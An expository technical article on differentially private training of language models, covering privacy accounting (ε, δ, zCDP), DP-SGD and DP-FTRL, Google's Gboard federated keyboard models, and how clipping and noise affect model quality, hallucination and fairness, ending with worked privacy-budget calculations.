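# Privacy budget, model quality and number of users in differentially private language model training

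## Differential privacy and how a language model is trained under it

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. It began as a tool for statistical databases. For instance, a hospital that publishes the average length of a stay wants that figure to be about the same whether or not a particular patient is in the records. DP also applies to language models, which are programs that learn from text to predict the next word. In this case, the computation is the training run, and the result is the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions.

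Language models can store pieces of their training text, which is a problem when that text is private. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* that what people type on a phone may include passwords, messages and search queries, and that a rare phrase can identify its writer. In *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) refer to a large body of work in which researchers recovered exact copies of training data from production models just by querying them.

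Differentially private training caps each person's influence on the model and adds random noise, both of which can make the model worse. How much worse depends on the strength of the privacy guarantee (the privacy budget) and the number of people who contribute data, so budget, quality and number of users have to be settled together.

A model trained with DP can still learn what many people have in common. If most Spanish speakers type "días" after "buenos", the model can learn that because the pattern does not depend on any one person's data. DP also does not address whether people agreed to the use of their data, or who may see the raw text. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) treat DP only as a standard for anonymization in their practical guide, *How to DP-fy ML*.

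### Neighbouring datasets and the privacy unit

The formal guarantee compares two training runs, one on a dataset D and one on a neighbouring dataset D′. Neighbours differ in one record, and there are three common conventions for how they may differ:

- add or remove the record;
- replace it with an empty record ("zero-out");
- replace it with any other record.

If a computation sums numbers between −1 and 1, removing one number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a +1 changes it by 2. The same stated budget therefore gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong under replacement as under the other two conventions. Google's keyboard models, which provide much of the evidence on private language models in production, use zero-out.

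The privacy unit is what counts as one record. It could be a training example, a stretch of text, a device or a person. This choice matters a great deal for language models because every typed word is a training example, and one user may supply thousands of them.

If a person types the same door code in twenty messages, protection for single messages means only that deleting any one of them would barely change the model. The model could still have learned the code from the other nineteen. Protection for the user means that deleting all twenty would barely change the model, which would not be true if the model had memorized the code.

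An example-level guarantee can be extended to cover a user, but it becomes much weaker. Ponomareva and colleagues give a case in which each user contributes at most 20 examples and the example-level budget is ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻²⁴ (both symbols are defined below). This implies a user-level budget of ε = 40 with δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is close to no formal protection. McMahan and colleagues judged this approach impractical for keyboard text and made each user's whole history the unit of privacy from the start.

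Published guarantees also differ in what they protect. When the training data is one long run of text, the basic method protects one sequence, whose length is set in the training software. The same privacy budget therefore protects more when a sequence is 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) long than when it is 32. Google's keyboard guarantees cover devices, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet counts as two users.

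### Stating the privacy budget

The standard form of the guarantee has two parameters. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one unit's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and over 7,000 at ε = 8.9. It is a worst-case limit, and actual attacks may reveal much less than it allows. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the data has no effect on the model, so the model learns nothing.

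The usual advice is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records, because a method could satisfy the definition and still expose each record outright with probability δ. In this worst case, the expected number of exposed records is δ times the number of records, or 0.0004 for four million devices and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The Gaussian noise normally used in private training does not expose records outright in this way. For the same noise, a smaller δ means a larger ε.

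Training takes thousands of steps, and (ε, δ) is an awkward currency for adding up their costs. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced a form that suits the job, zero-concentrated differential privacy or ρ-zCDP. Its starting point is the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability under D and its probability under D′. Training is random, so the privacy loss is random too. Roughly, (ε, δ)-DP requires that the loss exceed ε with probability at most δ. The zCDP condition constrains the whole distribution:

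D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα for every α > 1.

D_α is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Larger values of α give more weight to rare, large losses. In plainer terms, the privacy loss must have tails no heavier than a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. A smaller ρ means stronger privacy.

Three rules make ρ easy to work with.

**The Gaussian mechanism.** Let f be a quantity computed from the data, and let its sensitivity Δ be the most that one unit can change it. Publishing f plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ satisfies ρ-zCDP with

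ρ = Δ² / (2σ²).

Doubling the noise cuts ρ to a quarter. ρ depends only on the ratio of noise to sensitivity, which is called the noise multiplier, z = σ/Δ, so ρ = 1/(2z²). A noise multiplier of 1 gives ρ = 0.5 for one release, and a multiplier of 7 gives about 0.01. Groups are harder to protect than individuals because k people together can change f by kΔ, which multiplies their ρ by k².

If one release satisfies ρ₁-zCDP and another satisfies ρ₂-zCDP, the pair satisfies (ρ₁ + ρ₂)-zCDP. Ten releases that each satisfy 0.01-zCDP therefore satisfy 0.1-zCDP together. The rule still holds when each release depends on the results of earlier ones, as in training, where every step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

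**Post-processing.** A private result can be processed further without weakening the guarantee, as long as the original data isn't used again. Engineers can therefore compress a privately trained model or build a second feature on it under the same guarantee. For example, Smart Compose in Google's keyboard, which suggests longer stretches of text, reuses the next-word models and inherits their guarantee.

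To turn ρ into ε, start from the tails of the privacy loss. Bun and Steinke showed that under ρ-zCDP the loss exceeds ρ + λ with probability at most e^(−λ²/4ρ). Set that probability equal to δ, solve for λ, and the textbook conversion follows:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For ρ = 0.81 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ln(1/δ) is about 23.03, so the textbook formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) gives 0.81 + 8.64, or about 9.4. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports 8.9 for a model with exactly this ρ and δ. Both numbers are valid because the formula gives an upper bound on ε, which *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) describes as fairly tight but not optimal.

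*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives more such pairs for models that re-rank candidate words as a person types. The table lists the published values beside the textbook ones, all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Keyboard model | ρ | ε by the textbook formula | ε as published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, re-ranking | 0.32 | 5.7 | 5.13 | Xu and colleagues |
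| French, re-ranking | 0.61 | 8.1 | 7.31 | Xu and colleagues |
| Spanish (Spain), next word | 0.81 | 9.4 | 8.9 | Xu and Zhang |
| German, re-ranking | 0.89 | 9.9 | 9.01 | Xu and colleagues |
| Portuguese (Portugal), re-ranking | 0.99 | 10.5 | 9.56 | Xu and colleagues |

The Spanish model's published ε is only about 0.5 below the textbook value, while the German model's is 0.9 below, which suggests that the two publications converted ρ to ε differently. Small differences in ε between publications may therefore come only from the choice of conversion, so ρ is safer to compare.

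The method used to calculate ε can greatly change the result. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) considers a run of 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the data, with a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best general theorem then available gave ε ≈ 9.34. The paper's own method gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run because it proved a tighter bound on the privacy loss.

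Summarizing a guarantee as ρ introduces some slack. Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, measured this slack against Gaussian DP, which expresses a guarantee as the difficulty of telling apart two bell curves with centres μ apart. A μ-Gaussian guarantee implies ρ = μ²/2, but converting that ρ back to a Gaussian guarantee gives at best about 1.25μ when ρ is small, rising towards 2μ when it is large. This is because the same ρ also covers mechanisms that leak in less favourable ways than Gaussian noise does. Privacy accounting can avoid some of the slack by tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, use that kind of accounting to report ε for keyboard models.

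### One private training step

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeats one step. For each example in a batch, the software computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most increase the prediction error. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction.

Private training adds noise at each step, where it is easy to enforce a bound on the effect of one person's data. Abadi and colleagues explain why adding noise only to the finished model fails for neural networks. Nobody has a useful bound on how far one person's data can shift the final parameters, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

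With m participants in the step, who may be examples or users, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Compute an update for each participant separately. For an example, the update is its gradient. For a user, it is usually the total change in the parameters after a short spell of training on that user's data alone.
2. Clip each update to a maximum length C, the clip norm. An update u becomes u · min(1, C/‖u‖), so a short one passes unchanged and a long one shrinks to length C without changing direction.
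3. Sum the clipped updates. One participant can now move the sum by at most C, so the sensitivity is C under add-or-remove or zero-out.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by m to get a noisy average.
6. Update the model with that average.

Differentially private training has to clip each gradient before summing the gradients. Many engineers also clip gradients in ordinary training to keep it stable, but there they can clip the average instead. Clipping only the average would not protect privacy, because one huge gradient could already have dominated it.

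For a British English keyboard model, Xu and colleagues used a noise multiplier of z = 7 and m = 6,500 participants per round, and settled on a clip norm of 5. Clipping would shrink an update of length 20 to a quarter of its size and leave one of length 3 unchanged. The noise in each coordinate of the sum has standard deviation 7 × 5 = 35, or about 0.005 after division by 6,500. Because the clip norm scales signal and noise alike, the noise per participant, r = z/m, is easier to compare across models. Here it is about 0.001.

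Under the post-processing rule, steps 5 and 6 use none of the privacy budget, and neither does anything done to the model between training steps. The privacy guarantee covers the intermediate models as well as the final one.

DP-SGD is this procedure with fresh, independent noise at every step. Abadi and colleagues made it practical for deep neural networks. Its strong guarantees depend on choosing each step's participants at random and in secret, so that an outsider cannot tell whether a given person took part. McMahan and colleagues extended the method from protecting single examples to protecting all of a user's data, and tested it on a public dataset with 763,430 users. Their private next-word model matched the ordinary model's 17.5% accuracy with ε = 4.6 at δ = 10⁻⁹, but training it took about sixty times as much computation.

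DP-FTRL, named after an older family of learning algorithms called "follow the regularized leader", does not need random selection. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) built it on correlated noise, which in that version has a tree structure. Part of the noise added at one step is subtracted at later steps. Any single update may be noisier than under DP-SGD, but the running total of updates, which determines the final model, stays closer to its noise-free value. Participants may arrive in any order, provided that no one takes part too often.

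### A federated round

Keyboard models can learn from text that stays on people's phones through federated learning. Each round of federated learning is one training step as described above, with devices as the participants. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in Gboard, Google's keyboard app.

A phone becomes available when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. The server sends the current model to a group of available phones. Each phone briefly trains its copy on recently typed text, which never leaves the phone. It then calculates how the parameters changed, clips that change and uploads it. The server sums the changes as they arrive, adds noise and divides by m to produce the next model.

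The server can see individual updates in some set-ups. In the basic version, they reach Google's aggregation service, which combines them immediately and neither logs them nor gives anyone access to them. Users have to trust those controls. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, reduces the trust required by letting the server compute the sum without being able to read any single update, as long as the server and enough of the phones follow the protocol. DP does not protect a phone's update from the server in this design, because the server adds the noise only after summing and the DP guarantee covers only the models that training produces.

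Phones also make random selection hard, because they connect when their owners happen to plug them in and the number available rises and falls through the day. Google had been clipping and noising updates for its Spanish keyboard model since 2020, but it could not state a meaningful formal guarantee without control over who took part. DP-FTRL made such a guarantee possible without that control. In February 2022, McMahan and Thakurta announced a next-word model for Spanish in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*. To their knowledge, it was the first production neural network trained directly on user data to come with a formal DP guarantee.

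The model had about 1.3 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots. Training ran for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 devices in each round and no device taking part more than once in 24 hours. This gave ρ = 0.81 per device, the figure converted above. The model's quality was better than that of the previous Spanish model. McMahan and Thakurta compare their ρ with the 2.63 that the US Census Bureau chose for the 2020 census, but the comparison is loose because their guarantee covers everything on a device, while the Bureau's covers a person's census record.

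Four quantities run through that description, and they recur in every case of private training:

- **Noise**: the noise multiplier z, or the noise per participant r = z/m.
- **Participation**: how often one user may contribute. The minimum separation b is the smallest number of rounds between two contributions by the same user, and the maximum participations k is the most rounds in which any one user takes part.
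- **Rounds**: the number of training steps T.
- **Population**: the number N of distinct users whose data is available at all. For the Gboard models, Xu and colleagues estimate it at anywhere from 0.8 million devices, for Portuguese in Portugal, to 16.6 million, for Portuguese in Brazil.

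## How clipping and noise lower model quality

Clipping distorts the average update because it shrinks the longest updates most. Noise makes the change to every parameter less accurate, but it does not push the average in any particular direction.

### What clipping does to the average

*Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) shows that clipping a set of numbers at a threshold lowers their average by the total excess above the threshold divided by the number of values. For example, if the values are 1, 2, 3 and 14 and the threshold is 5, only 14 exceeds the threshold, by 9, so the average falls by 9/4, from 5 to 2.75.

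Clipping can also change the direction of the average update. Suppose nine users each send an update that moves parameter A by 3, and a tenth user sends one that moves parameter B by 20. The average moves A by 2.7 and B by 2. With a clip norm of 5, the average still moves A by 2.7 but moves B by only 0.5, so the model learns a quarter as much from the tenth user as it would without clipping.

Clipping lowers model quality mainly because it shrinks long gradients more than short ones, so examples with long gradients lose influence relative to the others. Shrinking every gradient equally would do little harm, because a higher learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each training step) would make up for it. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, deliberately clipped most gradients when they trained BERT models, which learn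 to fill in masked words. Every clipped example then had the same influence on the update, however badly the model predicted it.

More data does not always remove the bias that clipping causes. In a simulation of logistic regression with three parameters, *Online differentially private inference in stochastic gradient descent* (2025) found that estimates from clipped training stayed away from the true value even as the sample grew. *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that the bias vanishes in the limit if the clipping threshold is large enough. These results are compatible because a high threshold clips very little once training is close to the solution. Neural networks are harder to analyse, and for the broad class of problems that includes them, the error bound in *Balancing Utility and Privacy* (2025) contains a clipping term that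 does not shrink with longer training.

### What noise does to each step

After averaging, the noise in each parameter has standard deviation zC/m, or rC. The noise is independent across the d parameters, so its total length is about rC√d. Quadrupling the number of parameters therefore doubles the length of the noise, while the clip norm still limits the average update to length C.

Gboard's smaller next-word models have about 2.4 million parameters. With the British English settings (z = 7, C = 5 and m = 6,500), independent noise for a model of that size would have a length of about 8.3. Clipping limits the average update to a length of 5, so the noise would be longer than the signal in every round.

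Training still works because the noise is spread over millions of directions, and its standard deviation along the direction of the true update is only about 0.005. Consistent updates also accumulate faster than independent noise. Over 2,000 rounds, the sum of consistent updates grows 2,000-fold, while the noise grows only about 45-fold, the square root of 2,000.

The noise in the other directions does harm when steps are large. Let η be the learning rate, G the length of the average clipped gradient and h the curvature of the loss (the model's prediction error), assumed equal in every direction. One step then changes the expected loss by about

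−ηG² + ½hη²(G² + r²C²d).

The first term is the gain from moving the right way, and the second is the loss from overshooting. Noise enters only the second term, which grows with the square of the learning rate. The best learning rate is therefore

η = (1/h) · G² / (G² + r²C²d).

With G = 2 and noise of length 8.3, the best learning rate is about one eighteenth of the best rate without noise. Smaller steps slow learning, but a rate that works well without noise can stop a noisy run from learning at all.

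The best learning rate falls more gently in practice. McKenna and colleagues found that without noise, the best rate was 2⁻⁷ for every model size. With noise, it fell only gradually, though they tested no rates below 2⁻⁹. The loss of a real network does not curve equally in all directions, and these runs used Adam, an optimizer that takes smaller steps when gradients are noisy.

### Setting the clip norm

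Doubling the clip norm reduces the bias but doubles the noise. A higher clip norm can also let in more of the natural variation between participants. For updates with occasional extreme values, the variance bound in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025) rises with the clip norm even without privacy noise. Engineers have to balance these effects, and the right clip norm differs between models and languages.

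Adaptive clipping adjusts the clip norm during training. Each phone sends one extra bit indicating whether its update was shorter than the current estimate of the clip norm. The server adds noise to the count of these bits and adjusts the estimate until about half the updates are shorter than it. The tree of correlated noise in DP-FTRL is designed for a fixed clip norm, so Xu and colleagues applied a new value only when they restarted the tree, at round 128 and every 1,024 rounds after that.

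The extra bit barely increases the noise multiplier for the model, which by their formula rises from 7 to about 7.0004 when m = 6,500. However, the restarts complicate the privacy calculation, and in the British English run adaptive clipping gave a slightly weaker guarantee than a fixed norm. That run had to begin with a small clip norm because the noise from a large one could have ruined the model early in training. Its accuracy eventually caught up, and the clip norm estimate settled near 5, which became the fixed value.

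With adaptive clipping, the German next-word model made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. One plausible cause is a feedback loop in which noise damages the model, the damaged model produces longer updates, the clip norm rises to fit them, and the noise rises with the clip norm. Xu and colleagues found that a fixed clip norm was more reliable with many participants per round, and about as accurate or slightly better. They still recommend adaptive clipping for choosing the fixed value.

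### Noise per participant

The noise multiplier z matters for privacy, but model quality depends more on the noise left after averaging, r = z/m. Two runs show the difference:

- z = 7 with m = 6,500 gives r = 0.00108;
- z = 0.54 with m = 500 also gives r = 0.00108.

The first run, the larger of the two, is thirteen times noisier if judged by z alone. Xu and colleagues compared these two settings on more than three Gboard language tasks. Final accuracy was similar, or slightly better in the larger run, which also learned faster at the beginning. The larger run had much stronger privacy, with a ρ of about 0.01 for a single release instead of 1.7, but it needed thirteen times as many phones in each round.

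The comparison supports the working hypothesis that quality stays about the same or improves if z and m rise in proportion. This assumes that there is enough data to fill the larger rounds, and that privacy noise outweighs the randomness of which participants are in each round. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the second assumption holds in most practical settings.

McKenna and colleagues tested the hypothesis more closely by training a BERT model with 4.5 million parameters at three noise levels (values of r), each with batches of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 examples. At the lowest noise level, larger batches did better, as expected. But at the two higher levels, smaller batches reached a lower loss. At r = 2⁻¹⁵, for instance, the final loss on training text was 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192.

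The researchers ruled out the learning rate and overfitting as causes and saw the same pattern with separate training software, but could not explain it. In a model with 335 million parameters, the pattern appeared only at the highest noise level, r = 2⁻¹⁰, which is close to the Gboard value. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave very similar results throughout, so r seems to predict quality well once batches are large.

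Small batches still give weaker privacy for the same r. A batch of 128 needs a noise multiplier 64 times smaller than a batch of 8,192 does. That makes ρ for one release 4,096 times larger, before accounting for any privacy gain from random sampling.

### Why rare patterns disappear first

The same ratio explains which parts of language a private model fails to learn. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) analyses people who coordinate their data to steer a privately trained model. It splits the average clipped gradient into their share, α, and everyone else's. The split applies equally to people who use the same word without coordinating.

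Suppose a share α of users type a certain word, and a fraction s of each such user's clipped update concerns it. Each round then moves the model towards the word by about αsC, against noise of rC in that direction. The clip norm cancels. After T rounds with independent noise, the ratio of signal to noise is

αs√T / r.

With s = 1%, r = 0.00108 and 2,000 rounds, the ratio is about 200 for a word that half of all users type, so the model learns it easily. For a surname that one user in 10,000 types, the ratio is about 0.04, so the noise obscures it. Clipping can make this worse, because a model tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar text, and larger errors tend to produce longer gradients, which clipping shortens more.

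DP is meant to cause some of this loss, since a model should not learn a pattern that comes from one person. But clipping and noise work the same way on a door code as on a harmless place name or dialect word that a few hundred people use.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) used invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, to measure how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for 15 passes over the data, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.5.

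Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass to learn a fact, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of them. A version that started from random parameters needed 30 appearances even at ε = 1,311, which gives almost no formal protection, and learned nothing under any stricter budget.

These thresholds would probably be much lower in a large training run. The batches held only 64 examples, so at ε = 13 the noise per participant was about 0.011, ten times the Gboard level. Each pass covered only 580 examples, so a fact that appeared 60 times made up about a tenth of the data. The experiment is therefore less reliable as an estimate of how many repetitions a real model needs than as evidence that learning depends steeply on frequency.

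### False statements in generated text

Ramesh and colleagues found that when private models have not learned a fact, they often state something false (called hallucination) instead of leaving the fact out. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that did not exist when GPT-J was originally trained. They then gave each model an article's title, had it write the article, split the result into single claims and used another language model to check the claims against Wikipedia.

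They ran the same test on VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with DP from scratch, and on several non-private models. The table gives the average percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
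| GPT-J, fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 (1B), no DP | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), no DP | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| VaultGemma (1B), ε = 2 | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B), no DP | 27.7 | 39.1 |

On the AI articles, fine-tuning without DP raised GPT-J's score by 4.8 points. With DP at ε = 16, most of that gain disappeared, and at ε = 8 the model scored slightly lower than it did with no fine-tuning. The gap between training with and without DP is wider for models trained from scratch. On science, VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2 XL, whose training data predates the articles.

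Five graduate students found the same pattern when they rated claims about AI topics generated by the non-private GPT-J and the ε = 16 version. Among the better articles, the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

Part of GPT-J's drop in quality may come from the training schedule. The non-private version was trained for 15 passes with batches of 8 examples, and the private versions for 20 passes with batches of 4,096. If each article counts as one example, the non-private version received about 38,000 updates and the private versions about 100 each. Large batches are normal in private training, but the experiment does not separate their effect from the effects of clipping and noise. VaultGemma also lacks an exact non-private counterpart. Gemma 3 is the same size but was trained on different data, while Gemma 2 used the same data mixture but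 is twice the size.

Ramesh and colleagues also looked for a mechanism and found that the private versions of GPT-J spread their predictions over more possible next words. On familiar topics, the most likely words stayed much the same and accuracy did not fall. On new topics, the ranking changed more and some of the probability went to wrong answers. The same false claims came back in separate attempts, so the errors were not simply random. For example, when asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google coding system, the private models repeatedly described a video game.

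Measurements taken during fine-tuning suggest that both clipping and noise lower model quality. Clipping did the most harm early, when the gradients were large, and noise did more harm later, when the gradients had shrunk but the noise had not.

### Shorter and less varied text

Some organizations fine-tune a model with differential privacy (DP) to write synthetic records that they can share in place of real ones. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, tested how DP affects the quality of the generated text. They fine-tuned five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters on interviews about causes of death, book summaries and Reddit posts about mental health, at ε = 1, 5 and 10 and without DP.

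Output became shorter as the privacy budget tightened. In the three models that the paper discusses in detail, average length fell by 43% to 83%. Bloom had the largest drop, with death interviews averaging 184 tokens without DP and 31 at ε = 1. The paper reports these reductions as 77% to 494% because it divides the drop by the shorter length instead of the original length.

Grammar and variety declined less. On the death interviews, Bloom's score for grammatical correctness fell from 0.63 to 0.56, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.37 to 0.33.

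The effect on usefulness depended on the task. Çano and Habernal trained a classifier on the synthetic texts to predict the cause of death or the book's genre. Accuracy on cause of death fell by no more than four percentage points between no DP and ε = 1, probably because over 95% of the interviews name the cause outright. Accuracy on genre, which has 227 categories and few explicit clues, fell from 31–40% to about 10%.

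These results come from batches of only 8 or 16 examples, which make the noise per participant very high. They are therefore closer to a worst case than to what careful private training can achieve. In the Wikipedia experiment, which used batches of 4,096 and ε = 8, the texts on AI topics were only 7% shorter than without DP.

### Unequal loss between groups

If clipping and noise remove rare patterns first, model quality should drop most for people whose language is rare in the training data. Researchers have debated this since 2019, when Bagdasaryan and colleagues first showed that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) gives a theoretical account for small networks, in which under-represented groups have disproportionately higher error, partly because of clipping.

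The experimental evidence is less uniform. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) recounts a criticism that the early studies may have exaggerated the harm by reusing settings tuned for non-private models, since private training needs a different learning rate. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found the largest losses in the subgroups it classes as privileged, some of which fell below 5% accuracy. Social disadvantage is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a group will lose.

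Little of this work concerns language models. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 (1B) and Gemma 2 (2B). On pairs of sentences that differ in whether they contain a stereotype, VaultGemma preferred the stereotyped one 58% of the time, against 63% and 64% for the other two. This advantage was not consistent in text the models wrote. A preference for stereotypes is also different from unequal quality, and a model with flatter predictions may simply have weaker preferences of every kind.

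*The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that speakers of some dialects already get worse results at every stage of building a language model. The signal-to-noise arithmetic suggests that DP would widen these gaps for dialects that few users write in, but nobody appears to have measured this effect directly.

### Whether noise can also help

Noise can in principle improve a model. *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026) mentions that it may help training escape a poor solution. Noise may also act as regularization, stopping the model from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

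One of the Wikipedia experiments is a partial test. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J only on articles that it had probably seen before, then asked it about the new AI and science topics. The model had little new to learn and some risk of overfitting. This time the private models did better. On AI topics, the average share of supported claims was 32.7% without DP, 36.7% at ε = 16 and 37.4% at ε = 8. The private models also did better on science topics, although the published averages there are too high to match the published quartiles.

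This is a real advantage, but noise may not be its cause. The non-private model in the main experiment moved much further from its starting point, as expected from thousands of small-batch updates. If these runs used the same batch sizes as the main experiment, then making fewer updates or clipping the gradients could have protected the private models just as well. A fair test would change only the noise and keep the batch size, number of updates and clipping the same.

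McKenna and colleagues' BERT runs come closer to that design, with a fixed batch size of 1,024 and 18 noise levels. Loss rose as noise increased, apart from random variation. But those models trained for less than one full pass over their data, so there was little overfitting for regularization to reduce.

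## How noise, repeat participation and training length set the guarantee

According to Zhang and colleagues, the noise level, the limit on how often a device takes part, and the number of training rounds determine ρ for a Gboard model. The exact relationship follows from the earlier rules that one release with Gaussian noise has ρ = 1/(2z²) and that ρ adds up over releases.

### Independent noise

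Suppose the server adds fresh noise in every round, and an outsider may know who took part in which round. Each round that a user joins costs that user 1/(2z²). The other rounds cost nothing, because the user's data is not in their sums. Later updates do depend on a model that the user helped to train, but that model is already a private result, so the post-processing rule covers them. A user who takes part k times therefore has

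ρ = k / (2z²).

The guarantee has to hold for every user, so k is the number of times the most frequent participant takes part in training. With z = 7 and k = 4, ρ is 4/98, or about 0.04.

This formula does not include the number of rounds or the gap between participations, so a run of 900 rounds in which everyone takes part once has the same ρ as a single round. Choosing participants at random and in secret would lower ρ, but the formula holds without it.

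Independent noise gives a strong guarantee, with a ρ of 0.04, but the noise builds up in the model. After T rounds, the noise in the running total of updates has standard deviation zC√T in each parameter. After 930 rounds, that is about 30 times the noise of one round. DP-FTRL has a higher ρ for the same z, but much less noise builds up.

### Noise on a tree of rounds

The early DP-FTRL keyboard models got their correlated noise from a binary tree, in which each node is a block of training rounds. Each round is a block by itself. Rounds 0 and 1 also form a block of two, as do rounds 2 and 3, and those two blocks form a block of four, and so on. When a block is complete, the server sums all the clipped updates in it and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC.

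To estimate the running total, the server adds up the largest completed blocks that together cover the rounds so far. After seven rounds, these are rounds 0–3, rounds 4–5 and round 6, so the total contains three portions of noise instead of seven. After eight rounds, the single block 0–7 replaces those three, and the total contains only one portion. A run of 930 rounds never needs more than nine blocks, so the standard deviation of the noise in its running total is at most three times that of one block.

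The drawback is that blocks overlap. An update from round 0 enters the blocks for rounds 0, 0–1 and 0–3, and every larger completed block that starts at round 0. Kairouz and colleagues prove that one participation adds at most ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉/(2z²) to the privacy loss, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 930 rounds and z = 7, this gives 10/98, or about 0.10.

Repeat participation costs more. If a user takes part c times within one block, all c updates may point in the same direction, so together they can move the block's sum by cC. The sensitivity is c times as large, and the cost is c² times as large. Adding up the completed blocks gives

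ρ = Σ c² / (2z²).

Kairouz and colleagues illustrate the count with five rounds that use one training example each, in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 4. The completed blocks are the five single rounds, two pairs and one block of four. Example 1 appears in two single rounds, once in each pair and twice in the block of four, so its sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2² = 8. Examples 2 and 3 each have a sum of 3, and example 4 has a sum of 1 because the last round isn't part of any larger completed block. The guarantee must cover the example with the largest sum, so ρ = 8/(2z²).

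If example 1 had appeared in the first two rounds instead, both appearances would have fallen in the same pair, and its sum would have been 1 + 1 + 2² + 2² = 10. Participations that are close together share more blocks, and each block shared by two appearances adds 2² = 4 to the sum, instead of the 2 that two separate blocks would add.

The 2021 conference version of Kairouz and colleagues' DP-FTRL paper did not account for one user contributing to the same block more than once. They later corrected the accounting for trees that span several passes over the data, which raised the ε at which DP-FTRL began to outperform DP-SGD in long runs.

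### Two keyboard models worked through

Xu and colleagues trained the German next-word model for T = 930 rounds with z = 7. Each device took part at most k = 4 times, at least b = 212 rounds apart. A device that took part as early and as often as these limits allow would do so at rounds 0, 212, 424 and 636.

No two of these participations can fall in the same block of 128 rounds or fewer. The eight block sizes in that range (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128) each contribute 4 to the sum, for a total of 32.

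Among the blocks of 256 rounds, rounds 0 and 212 share the block 0–255, which contributes 2² = 4. Rounds 424 and 636 are in separate blocks and contribute 1 each, so blocks of this size contribute 6 in total.

The only completed block of 512 rounds is 0–511. It contains three participations, so it contributes 3² = 9. Round 636 is in block 512–1023, but training stops before that block ends, so the server never computes its sum.

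The total is 32 + 6 + 9 = 47. With z = 7, 2z² is 98, so

ρ = 47/98 = 0.48,

which is the published value.

The US English model ran for 2,800 rounds with b = 371 and k = 7, so the earliest possible participations are at rounds 0, 371, 742, 1113, 1484, 1855 and 2226. The table compares the two calculations.

| Block length in rounds | German | US English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 128 (eight sizes) | 8 × 4 = 32 | 8 × 7 = 56 |
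| 256 | 2² + 1 + 1 = 6 | 7 |
| 512 | 3² = 9 | 2² + 1 + 2² + 1 + 1 = 11 |
| 1,024 | none completed | 3² + 3² = 18 |
| 2,048 | none completed | 6² = 36 |
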